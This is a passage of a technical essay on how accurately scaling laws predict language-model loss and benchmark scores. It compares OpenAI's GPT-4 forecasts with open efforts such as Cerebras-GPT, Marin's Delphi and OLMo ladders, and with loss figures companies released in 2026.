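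A developer's forecast can be compared with a simpler method, such as drawing a straight line through the two largest small runs on a plot with logarithmic scales and extending it. If law A is true, the line gives a loss of 0.89 for the large run instead of 1.20, so a forecast close to 1.20 would show real skill. The line is much more accurate over a short distance, so a small error in the developer's forecast is less impressive there.

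### Kaplan, Chinchilla and errors that don't look like noise

The disagreement between Kaplan and colleagues and Hoffmann and colleagues shows that such choices can mislead capable researchers. The dispute was over the best model size for a given compute budget, not a missed forecast of loss, but both teams reached their answers by fitting curves to smaller runs. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues put the power at about 0.50. If compute grows ten-thousandfold, the first estimate implies about 830 times as many parameters, and the second about 100 times as many.

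Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every amount of text, so their losses for shorter training came from runs whose learning rate had not yet come down. *Scaling Laws*, an online text, explains that this flaw made training on fewer tokens look less effective for smaller models than it was, and so biased the advice towards large models trained on relatively little text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

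The schedule may not be the main explanation. Kaplan and colleagues also left out of their parameter counts the parameters that convert tokens into numbers, which make up a large share of a small model but a negligible share of a big one. Applying Chinchilla's law to models of the sizes they trained, with parameters counted their way, gives a power of 0.78, close to their 0.73. On this account, their measurements were largely sound, but they wrongly assumed that a power that holds among small models would hold at every size.

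Hoffmann and colleagues' law has also needed some correction, since Epoch AI's *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* found one of their fits inconsistent with how they had trained Chinchilla. Their main advice seems more robust. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) deliberately distorted the model sizes in four ways and found that the key results survived sizeable distortions, but were most sensitive to additive or systematic errors. This fits the history, because leaving out one group of parameters is an error of that type.

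Systematic errors are especially dangerous for a forecaster because they don't make the points scatter. If a developer miscounts compute or mistunes its models in a way that varies smoothly with size, the small runs can still fall on a neat curve that gives the wrong forecast. A large run that matches its forecast is some evidence against such an error, since a wrong slope would probably have produced a visible miss at GPT-4's extrapolation factor. But the evidence is much weaker if the developer could still adjust the fit after seeing the result.

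### Loss forecasts that outsiders can inspect

Cerebras-GPT is the closest open comparison in time. Dey and colleagues published it in April 2023, a month after the GPT-4 report. They trained all seven models on a public collection of text, with about 20 tokens per parameter, and released the models and code. From the models with up to 6.7 billion parameters they estimated the loss of the 13-billion-parameter model, and the result was within 0.5% of the estimate. They also published a law with all its constants:

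L = (C / 5.984 × 10²²)^(−0.0737) + 0.5066

Anyone can therefore check the arithmetic. For the largest model, the published law gives a loss of 1.580, and Dey and colleagues measured 1.572. The law is less accurate for two of the smaller models. Its loss is about 0.8% too high for the 2.7-billion-parameter model and 1% too low for the 6.7-billion-parameter model, so the close match on the largest model was partly luck. Dey and colleagues say they were lucky with the settings of the 2.7-billion-parameter model.

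A straight line through the published figures for the two models just below the largest predicts a loss of 1.61 for the largest, which is 2.6% too high. The error in Dey and colleagues' forecast was about a fifth as large. But the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, used only 3.7 times the compute of the next largest, so this was a small extrapolation compared with OpenAI's.

Delphi extrapolates much further. Its largest model has 25 billion parameters and used 10²³ FLOP, 300 times as much as the runs behind the forecast. Besides the models and the recipe, Marin has released the data behind its graphs, with links to the logs of individual runs, and code that rebuilds the training text from public sources. It also trained models between the fitted range and the largest run, some of them several times with different random seeds. These show whether the curve held in between, which the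 largest run alone cannot show. The forecast's error of 0.2% is smaller than the 0.35% variation between seeds that Dey and colleagues reported in their models, so Marin probably had some luck as well, though its recipe may vary less between seeds.

| Forecast | Target run, FLOP | Extrapolation factor | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras-GPT, largest model | 2.3 × 10²² | 3.7 | within 0.5% |
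| Particle physics models, five runs | up to 3.4 × 10²⁰ | up to 113 | 0.66% at worst |
| Delphi, largest model | 10²³ | 300 | within 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | not published | at least 10,000 | "high accuracy" |

In *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) extrapolated about as far as Delphi did. They trained 104 models and predicted the losses of two larger runs from experiments that used 300 times less compute. One of the larger runs trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on far more text than Hoffmann and colleagues would recommend. Companies often do this because a smaller model is cheaper to run, but a law fitted only to models trained on the recommended amount of text for their size would not cover such a run.

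DeepSeek LLM probably involved a longer extrapolation. By the company's own formulas, 67 billion parameters is the best size for a budget of about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 1,300 times that of its largest small run. This estimate of the distance doesn't show how accurate a forecast was. The case is more useful for showing the kind of groundwork that such a long extrapolation requires, such as the eight budgets and the fitted formulas for the settings.

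Marin has since repeated the exercise with a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of the network's many parts, so the model uses a fraction of its parameters at a time. Liang (2026) wrote in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the team had registered a loss of 2.252 for a model of this type with 129 billion parameters. Hall (2026) reports in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the run landed within 1% of the forecast. The page that reproduces Liang's post describes the team as having beaten its prediction. A lower loss means a better model, but a loss below the forecast is as much a prediction error as one above it. According to Hall, the new design needed, in theory, 6.7 times less compute than the Delphi recipe, so reusing the Delphi curve would have produced a badly wrong forecast.

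The next model in the series has 535 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them at a time. Training it on 18 trillion tokens, at six operations per active parameter per token, takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 25 times the compute of Delphi's largest run and perhaps an eighth of GPT-4's, if the leaked hardware figures for GPT-4 are right. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced on 2 September that the team had publicly predicted the finished model's loss on Paloma, a standard collection of texts for measuring loss. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, records that pretraining ended on 5 November. During the run the team updated the mix of training text, later moved to a second phase of that mix, and twice increased the length of text the model processes at once. Any of these changes could shift the loss, so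 a fair comparison with the forecast has to separate the changes the team had planned for from those it hadn't.

These cases make OpenAI's claim more believable, because they show that careful teams can predict the loss of a much larger model to within 1%. None of the errors in the table comes from an extrapolation as long as OpenAI's, and errors tend to grow as extrapolations get longer. But OpenAI didn't claim an error of 0.2%, and a forecast that missed by 2% or 3% would still have looked accurate on its graph. The open successes with the longest extrapolations are also more recent. Marin could draw on several more years of published research on tuning models across sizes, so its results are weaker evidence about what OpenAI could do in 2022.

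OpenAI's account also has to meet a much higher standard than feasibility. Delphi's success can't show whether OpenAI graphed its only forecast or the best of several with different floors and different selections of runs. Published successes may also make the method look more reliable than it is, since developers have little reason to mention forecasts that fail. Marin published a forecast for its 535-billion-parameter model two months before training ended, so it could no longer keep a failure quiet. OpenAI could have done so with GPT-4, because it disclosed its loss forecast only when it announced that the forecast had succeeded.

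## How a benchmark score is predicted, and how often that works

A developer who can predict a model's loss to within 1% still doesn't know how many programming problems the model will solve. For its HumanEval forecast, OpenAI used a separate formula that relates test results directly to training compute:

−mean(log p) = α × C^(−k)

Here p is a model's pass rate on one problem, and the mean is over a group of problems. OpenAI estimated the positive constants α and k from the small models. C is again compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, so the forecast for GPT-4 is α.

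Suppose α is 0.5 and k is 0.15, both invented values. The last column of the table gives the pass rate each problem would have if all the problems in the group were equally hard.

| Compute (GPT-4 = 1) | Negative mean log | Equivalent pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.97 | 1.9% |
| 10⁻³ | 1.41 | 24% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 61% |

OpenAI called the relationship approximate and noted that larger models sometimes do worse on an individual problem. Averaging over a group of problems smooths out some of these reversals. Unlike the formula for loss, this one has no floor, so it implies that a model trained with enough compute would pass every time.

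OpenAI required every small model in the fit to have solved every problem at least once, because the formula uses logarithms and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. If a model never solved one of the problems, its average for the whole group would be infinite.

Rare successes also make the average noisy. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average has a 90% chance of failing all 1,000 attempts in a test. If it succeeds once, its measured pass rate is one in 1,000, ten times too high. In a group of 23 problems, that error moves the average by 0.1. Keeping only the problems with at least one success also favours these lucky results, so the weakest models may look slightly better than they are.

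### The mean log is not the pass rate

OpenAI wrote that it had predicted "the pass rate" on part of HumanEval, which most readers would take to mean the average share of answers that pass. The mean log pass rate doesn't determine that share. A model that passes two problems at rates of 0.5 and 0.5 has the same mean log pass rate (−0.69) as one that passes them at 0.9 and 0.278, but the first model's average pass rate is 0.50 and the second's is 0.59.

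The gap can be much wider in a larger group. With 23 problems, a mean log of −0.69 could come from a pass rate of 50% on every problem, or from 100% on 22 problems and almost 0% on the last, which averages 96%. OpenAI grouped problems by difficulty, so pass rates within a group surely varied much less than that, but its graph doesn't show the rates for individual problems.

The mean log also gives a lot of weight to progress on hard problems. Raising the pass rate on one problem from one in 1,000 to one in 100 increases the mean log more than raising the rate on three problems from 50% to 100%, although a user would hardly notice the first change. This sensitivity helps forecasters because it reveals steady improvement in small models whose ordinary scores are still close to zero.

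### Problems that small models cannot solve

OpenAI hypothesised that its formula holds for every HumanEval problem. It left the 15 hardest out of the forecast, so its results can't support the hypothesis where it is most doubtful. The omission also leaves the score on the whole test uncertain. If OpenAI had correctly predicted that GPT-4 would average 70% on the other 149 problems, the overall score could still have been anywhere from 64% to 73%.

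On a harder test, the same rule could exclude nearly every problem. OpenAI's exam results for GPT-4 include 45 hard problems from Leetcode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. GPT-3.5 solved none of them and GPT-4 solved three. The small models used for the forecast were probably weaker than GPT-3.5, so OpenAI would have had nothing to extrapolate from unless those models had produced some successes over a very large number of attempts.

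### An open test of a similar formula

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested a scaling law based on OpenAI's. They used the open Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and 128 problems from each of two mathematics tests, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). They fitted the law to models trained with less compute, predicted the result of the model trained with the most, and repeated this with different compute limits for the models in the fit.

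On GSM8K, Schaeffer and colleagues' forecasts became reliable only when the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. The error in the negative log of the pass rate then levelled off at around 10%. For a pass rate of 50%, an error of that size would put the forecast between 47% and 54%. With only smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable.

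This makes OpenAI's extrapolation factor of at least 1,000 look ambitious, but it isn't a direct test of OpenAI's method. Schaeffer and colleagues averaged the pass rates before taking the logarithm, which lets easy problems dominate. They also didn't sort problems by difficulty, which they thought might improve predictions, and they used models that were only partway through training. On MATH, the exponent of their law was stable over a factor of about 1,000, so how far such a law works may depend on the test.

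### From compute to loss to score

Many researchers instead forecast a score in two steps. They first predict the model's loss on the correct answers to the test questions, then convert this loss into a score using a curve fitted to smaller models. The curve is usually S-shaped, because weak models do no better than guessing and strong models approach a perfect score.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used this method for Llama 3, a family of models whose largest has 405 billion parameters. Meta predicted the score on one test, ARC-Challenge, which consists of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. It first had to find the best model size at each of several small compute budgets.

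Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, applied a cheaper version to the open OLMo 2 models. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, with four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four amounts of text for each size. In the first step they fitted this law:

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and L is the loss on the correct answers. The other letters are constants that Bhagia and colleagues fitted separately for each test. In the second step, they fitted the S-shaped curve to about 1,400 saved versions of the small models.

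The targets were a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. Training them took about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest small run. The forecasts for both models were within 2 percentage points of the actual scores on four of the eight multiple-choice tests. Those four included MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects, and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the sensible continuation of an everyday scene. The average error over all eight tests was 3.8 points for the smaller model and 4.2 for the larger.

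The forecasts were much worse on ARC-Challenge, where the predicted scores for the two targets were 17% and 18% too low. Most of the error came from the first step, which predicted losses that were 7% and 9% too high. But the size of the error in the loss is a poor guide to the size of the error in the score. On CommonsenseQA, another multiple-choice test, the first step was even less accurate, yet the score forecasts missed by only 4% and 5%.

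Bhagia and colleagues also tried using the loss on ordinary web text instead of the loss on the correct answers. This cut the prediction error on ARC-Challenge from 17% to 1.4% for the smaller target model, but raised the error on MMLU from 0.7% to 5% for the larger one. Without the large model's results, a forecaster can't be sure which loss will work better on a given test.

The second step assumes that two models with the same loss have the same abilities. *Small-Scale Experiments*, by Lourie and colleagues, relies on earlier evidence that this holds across model sizes and designs if the models were trained on the same data. A developer who improves the training data between the small runs and the large one may therefore predict the loss correctly but get the benchmark score wrong.

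### Fitting scores directly

In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) argue that predicting a test score directly from compute works better than predicting loss first and then the score from loss. They fitted the negative logarithm of the score to a power of compute. OpenAI's formula has the same form, except that Apple's researchers took the logarithm of the average score. For multiple-choice tests, they first adjusted the scores so that random guessing counted as zero.

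They fitted this law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and tested it on models with up to 6.7 times that compute. The average error over twelve tests was 2.0 points. It was 1.7 points on HumanEval and 5.6 on GSM8K. On LBPP, another programming test, the error was only 1.5 points, but that was 13% of the score because the models solved few of the problems.

In a separate comparison on their own models, Krajewski and colleagues found that direct fitting missed by 1.5 points on average, while two versions of the two-step method missed by 4.4 and 4.7. They attribute the larger misses to errors in the first step carrying over into the second. Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite, with an average error of more than 30 points when they tried to predict scores in a single step.

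Bhagia and colleagues extrapolated much further than Krajewski and colleagues, from smaller models, and used a different equation for their single-step forecasts. Krajewski and colleagues excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, and they report that direct fitting becomes reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which varies by test. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) likewise describes direct fitting as suitable for tasks on which models already score above chance. Direct fitting is probably the better choice for short extrapolations when the small models can already do the task. Neither team's comparison shows which method would be better when extrapolating by a factor of 1,000.

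### Where the forecasts fail

Multiple-choice scores can be erratic even when a model's predictions improve smoothly. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) attribute much of the problem to changes in the probabilities that models give to the wrong answers. For example, a small model might give the right answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong answer 1%, with the rest spread over other possible text, so it picks the right answer. A larger model might raise these to 4% and 5%. Its loss on the right answer has improved, but it now gets the question wrong.

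Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely results on individual questions tracked compute in five families of models. On ARC-Challenge, the correlation between compute and the log-probability of the correct answer was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they measured that probability relative to the other available answers, the share fell to about 40%, and it fell further when they marked each answer right or wrong. They found the same pattern on other tests, so predicting a multiple-choice score also requires predicting how much probability models will give the wrong answers.

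In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from the work of Gadre and colleagues and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, were noisy, or showed no trend.

Some of these patterns came from the experiment rather than the task. Results on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in the data from Gadre and colleagues but improved smoothly in another team's experiments, which used more answer choices. Changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which of two sets of training data seemed better for a task. The 39% figure therefore applies to one collection of tasks and models and isn't a general success rate for forecasts. It also can't be applied directly to OpenAI's claim, because HumanEval requires models to write a full answer and none of the 46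 tasks did.

Tests also differ in how much a model's score varies during training. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measured this by comparing the last 30 saved versions of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 30 tests. Tests with more variable scores tended to have larger forecast errors, with a correlation of 0.65. The paper points out that when a forecast's error is smaller than this variation, the close match is partly luck.

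They used models with about a billion parameters or fewer to predict the 13-billion-parameter model's HumanEval score, and were off by 9% of the actual score. By the same measure, the error was 24% on MBPP, another set of short Python problems, and 39% on GSM8K.

### Why some results look so much better

| Forecast | Extrapolation factor | What it predicted | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | up to 6.7 | scores on 12 tests | 2.0 points on average |
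| OLMo ladder, smaller target | about 80 | scores on 8 tests | 3.8 points on average |
| OLMo ladder, larger target | about 200 | scores on 8 tests | 4.2 points on average |
| Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) | up to about 100 | pass rate on GSM8K | about 10% of the negative log |
| GPT-4 | at least 1,000 | mean log pass rate on 23 problems | "very accurate" |

Distance explains some of the differences in the table, but the choice of tests probably matters as much. Bhagia and colleagues left out two tests in advance because the results were noisy. Among the tests they kept, MMLU and HellaSwag have far more questions than the others, which makes their scores steadier. OpenBookQA has only 500 questions and was much harder to predict. A team that picks large tests on which its small models already do better than chance will report much smaller errors than one that uses whatever tests are popular.

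The choice of metric can matter even more. When Heineman and colleagues replaced each test's usual score with the loss on the correct answers, the forecast error fell from 24% to 1% on MBPP and from 39% to 6% on GSM8K. Errors fell on 73% of the tests. But a forecast of this loss doesn't show how many problems the model will solve.

Averaging over tests helps prediction when their irregularities are unrelated and partly cancel out. Gadre and colleagues found that the average error over many tasks was predictable and left individual tasks to future work. Lourie and colleagues drew their pessimistic figure from the same experiments, finding that most of the individual tasks were not predictable, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

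Averaging doesn't always reduce the error, however. Heineman and colleagues got an error of 2.3% for the average of all 30 tests, but 46% for the average of six mathematics tests, which was worse than for GSM8K alone. Their small models could barely do mathematics, which is probably why the forecasts failed together. Someone worried about a particular dangerous ability also can't rely much on an accurate forecast of an average.

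### One group of problems from one test

OpenAI's method avoids several of these difficulties. HumanEval has no fixed list of wrong answers, and sampling each problem repeatedly gives a pass rate that can rise gradually, rather than a single right or wrong result. OpenAI also grouped problems of similar difficulty and took the logarithm of the pass rate, which makes progress visible even when the rate is very low. Its success on 23 problems is therefore more believable than an equally long-range forecast of a multiple-choice score would be.

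That success is still a poor guide to the method's usual accuracy. OpenAI graphed a group of problems on which it could measure the small models' pass rates well, and work by Heineman and colleagues suggests that less noisy results are easier to forecast.

An error that matters to users could also be too small to notice on the graph. If GPT-4's pass rate was 67% on every problem in the group and the forecast was 61%, the two points would be 0.09 apart on an axis that runs from 0 to 5, or about a fiftieth of its height. That forecast would be about 9% too low, which matches the error that Heineman and colleagues found for HumanEval over a much shorter extrapolation.

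For the easiest problems, the scale instead magnifies small errors. If the forecast is 99% and the result is 97%, the negative log is about three times the predicted value. A formula with no floor on the negative log is likely to be too optimistic near 100%, since an ambiguous problem or an occasional slip can keep even a very strong model from passing every time. This may be why GPT-4 fell short of the forecast on the easiest group.

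A method that predicts scores accurately on one test may be less accurate even on a similar one. HumanEval and MBPP both ask for short Python programs, but when Heineman and colleagues used the same small models and method to predict scores on both, their error was more than twice as large on MBPP.

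## Later claims and the loss figures published in 2026

No leading company has repeated OpenAI's GPT-4 forecasting exercise on a larger model and published the details, which makes the original forecasts harder to judge. Later statements have mostly been shorter and vaguer. In November and December 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic released losses for some of their models, which companies usually keep secret. These losses are measurements of finished models, so they can't show whether anyone predicted them.

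### GPT-4.5

In a 2025 conversation about training GPT-4.5, OpenAI staff said they thought two features defined the GPT models. The first was that developers can predict a model's test loss, and the second was that a lower test loss makes a model more intelligent in ways that are hard to pin down. The first claim is about GPT models in general. Alongside this claim, OpenAI didn't provide a forecast for GPT-4.5 or the small runs that such a forecast would be based on.

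The staff said they did several very large trial runs before the main one and spent much of the main run watching loss curves. When asked how often something looked really bad and then turned out to be fine, one of them guessed about half the time.

Both habits are sensible, but they would make a successful forecast less impressive. A very large trial run shortens the extrapolation, so GPT-4.5's loss may have been easier to predict than GPT-4's. And if engineers notice the loss drifting from the expected curve and fix the cause, the fix is part of the reason the final loss matches the forecast. An outsider would need to know the size of the largest trial run and what the team changed during training to judge how much of the match was due to the scaling law.

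The model's disappointing reception is poor evidence about whether it performed as predicted. Transformer reports that it seemed to support headlines from late 2024 that scaling was dead. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, disagreed, writing that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, was only on hold while companies used up cheaper gains from training models to reason. A scaling law predicts modest improvements from large increases in compute, so a model could match its forecast exactly and still seem poor value. OpenAI charged 15 times as much for text sent to GPT-4.5 as for text sent to GPT-4o.

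### Claims by other developers

Much of what the public knows about other companies' largest training runs comes from unnamed sources. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, from December 2024, collects several such reports. Bloomberg reported that a forthcoming version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus was behind schedule. SemiAnalysis replied that Anthropic had finished training Claude 3.5 Opus and that it performed well, "scaling appropriately". In its account, Anthropic kept the model private and used it to improve a smaller one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

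These reports don't necessarily conflict, because they don't specify what the companies expected. Google may have had a commercial target in mind, which a model can miss even if its loss is as predicted. "Scaling appropriately" could refer to loss, test scores or both. The description is SemiAnalysis's, so it doesn't show that Anthropic claimed to have met a forecast.

xAI's Grok 4 is similarly unhelpful. According to Transformer, xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, but reviewers didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some people suspect xAI's training methods were less efficient than its competitors'. If so, its small runs would probably have been inefficient too, and a scaling law fitted to them could still have predicted Grok 4's loss correctly.

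Anthropic has also made a forecasting claim, though only in passing. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, responded to OpenAI's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can be used, for example, to forecast a model's strength after pretraining.

This is the same kind of claim as OpenAI's, with less detail. Kaplan doesn't name a model whose performance Anthropic forecast or give the size of the error. "Strength" could mean the loss or performance on tests. The claim would also be hard to check because it concerns models before reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for completing tasks well. Customers can normally use a model only after that stage. Kaplan is well placed to know whether such forecasts work, and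 his statement is some evidence that Anthropic relies on them, but outsiders can't judge the forecasts' accuracy from it.

The table ranks developers' claims by how much they published to support them.

| Disclosure | Claim | What the developer said it could predict |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion only | OpenAI staff on GPT-4.5, 2025 | Test loss of GPT models in general |
| Assertion only | Kaplan, 2026 | A model's strength after pretraining |
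| Graphs without a unit of compute | GPT-4, 2023 | Loss on company code, and results on 23 programming problems |
| Graph with units | Llama 3, 2024 | Score on ARC-Challenge |
| Constants | Cerebras-GPT, 2023 | Loss of the 13-billion-parameter model |
| Full data | Delphi | Loss of the 25-billion-parameter model |

Despite their omissions, the two graphs OpenAI published in 2023 to support its claim are better evidence than anything OpenAI or Anthropic has published with its more recent statements. The comparison is a little unfair because the recent statements come from a conversation and an essay on another subject, but neither company has published a more detailed account that could replace them in the table.

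### What the companies released in 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published losses on its internal code for 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards. All the losses are for base models, meaning models after pretraining only. In the accompanying essay, Pachocki gives approximate losses of 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing new mathematics.

These numbers are logarithms of perplexity, which expresses a model's average uncertainty about the next token as a number of equally likely options. If the logarithms are natural, the perplexity was 2.7 for GPT-3.5, 2.5 for GPT-4, and 2.1 for the model at 0.76.

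Microsoft then gave a single figure. In a statement quoted by thezvi, Suleyman said MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, about the same as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. He said the figures were directly comparable because the two companies' models use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, which runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Anthropic measured the losses on its own data and in its own units, so readers can compare the curve's shape with OpenAI's, but not its height. A Claude model with a lower reported loss than GPT-4 isn't necessarily better at predicting text.

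To show how much loss can leave out, Kaplan also compared OpenAI's figures with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. Two Chinese outlets report the comparison, IT之家 and 凤凰网科技, the latter in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

| Model | Log-perplexity on OpenAI's code | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
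| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o1 and o3 had much more reinforcement learning than GPT-4o, which raised their scores without changing the loss much. The capability scores of GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart, but their losses are so close that a forecast as accurate as Marin's for Delphi, within 0.2%, could barely distinguish them. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores below both o1 and o3.

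Kaplan found the same pattern in Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140. Faisal quotes him as saying that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. Pachocki had already acknowledged in his essay that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing, greatly increases capabilities without lowering perplexity.

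Pachocki and Kaplan disagree more about what to measure than about the facts. Pachocki expects new abilities to come mainly from better pretraining, so he wants to track the base model. Kaplan's examples show that the finished product can improve a great deal while the base model stays nearly the same. Researchers at Google DeepMind also caution that a low perplexity score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS.

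### Why these figures do not test the 2023 claim

The companies released only results, without forecasts or data from small runs. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) plots OpenAI's loss figures against each model's release date because OpenAI didn't give the training compute. The models differ in training data and methods as well as in size, so the resulting curve isn't a scaling law, though it looks a little like one.

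Those differences are probably large. OpenAI attributes the steep fall in its losses during 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to AI systems helping with the work. It doesn't say how much of the fall came from compute alone, the part a scaling law fitted to small runs would predict.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and another author of the 2020 paper, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, some with much less. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that he credits better algorithms for many of the recent gains in capability. If the leaked hardware figures for GPT-4 are right, 10²⁶ FLOP is only about five times what OpenAI used to train that model.

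The limit can't be matched to points on Anthropic's loss curve, though, because McCandlish didn't say which models fall below it. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that McCandlish confirmed the figure includes training after pretraining. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the largest models could have used more, since the limit applies only to "most" models. Even an exact limit would be too imprecise for a scaling law, because a model that used 10²⁵ FLOP and one that used nine times as much would both fall below it.

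The losses of GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 seem to allow an estimate of the irreducible loss despite the missing data. OpenAI staff said that by convention each whole version number stands for a hundredfold increase in compute, which suggests about a tenfold increase from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The loss fell by 0.034, from about 0.91 to 0.876. If both models followed one scaling law with the exponent found for Cerebras-GPT, about 0.074, ten times the compute would remove 16% of the reducible loss. GPT-4's reducible loss would then have been about 0.22, which puts the irreducible loss at about 0.69.

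With an exponent of 0.15, the same calculation puts the floor at 0.79. That can't be right, because OpenAI has since trained a model with a loss of 0.76, so the figures seem to rule out a steep law. But the calculation works only if GPT-4.5 was just a larger GPT-4, trained on the same kind of data with the same methods. If OpenAI improved its methods between the two models, some of the fall in loss came from those improvements, and neither estimate of the floor is reliable. The tenfold figure may also be only approximate.

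### Matching 0.91 to the old graph

A more modest use of the new figures would be to check where OpenAI put GPT-4 on its 2023 loss graph. If GPT-4's loss of 0.91 is in natural-log units, it equals 1.31 bits per token, which is compatible with the graph, where GPT-4's point lies between 1 and 2 bits. If it were in bits, it would fall below the bottom of the graph's axis.

This is a very weak test. GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 converts to 1.43 bits, which is 0.12 higher, or about a fortieth of the height of the axis. Someone reading the graph by eye might struggle to tell whether GPT-4's point matched GPT-4's loss or GPT-3.5's.

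The axis label, "bits per word", weakens the comparison further if OpenAI meant words literally. At two tokens per word, 1.31 bits per token becomes 2.63 bits per word, which no longer fits the graph. At one and a half tokens per word it becomes 1.97, which is still below 2, so the graph is compatible with more than one reading of its label.

OpenAI also changed its tokenizer when it released GPT-4o. It could have reported GPT-4's result as measured with the old tokenizer, or adjusted it to be comparable with later models. If OpenAI adjusted it, 0.91 would differ from the figure behind the 2023 graph even if both came from exactly the same text.

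OpenAI may well have used different text for the 2026 figures than for the 2023 graph. Pachocki describes the 2026 figures as results on OpenAI's "current main evaluation dataset", which suggests that the company has used others. OpenAI presumably took the text for the 2023 graph from its codebase in 2022 or earlier. In the 2025 conversation, staff said that the internal codebase was still their best held-out text, so the company has evidently kept using the same type of test. But code from some years could be easier to predict than code from others, and this could change the loss by more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

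Even a perfect match would confirm only that OpenAI had plotted GPT-4's actual loss correctly. The dotted line was the forecast, and the 2026 figures don't show when OpenAI drew it or how many other lines it had considered.

The new figures would be more useful if OpenAI published the constants of its 2023 formula, including c, its estimate of the irreducible loss. A loss of 0.76 is about 1.10 bits per token. If OpenAI's formula was fitted to the same text and tokens, a c of, for example, 1.2 bits would be too high to be the true irreducible loss. The forecast for GPT-4 might still have been good, but the error in c would be a reason to doubt forecasts that extrapolate further with the same formula.

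### Is the acceleration real?

In an analysis published at METR, Cotra and colleagues fitted two joined straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures, excluding an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the faster rate, it would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months. Outsiders could check this forecast if OpenAI kept publishing its losses. But the forecast would extend a trend over time without using small training runs, so its success wouldn't be evidence for the method that OpenAI described in 2023.

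According to thezvi, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

The small size of the test set probably could not by itself explain the recent fall. If the set contained only as much information as 10,000 independent tokens, and the penalty typically varied by about 2 from one token to the next, the average would have a standard error of 0.02, compared with the difference of 0.15 between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76. Much of that error would also cancel out in the comparison, because both models predicted the same text. The set's size is a more serious problem for tiny differences, such as the 0.002 between GPT-4o and o3, and the set may not be typical of code in general.

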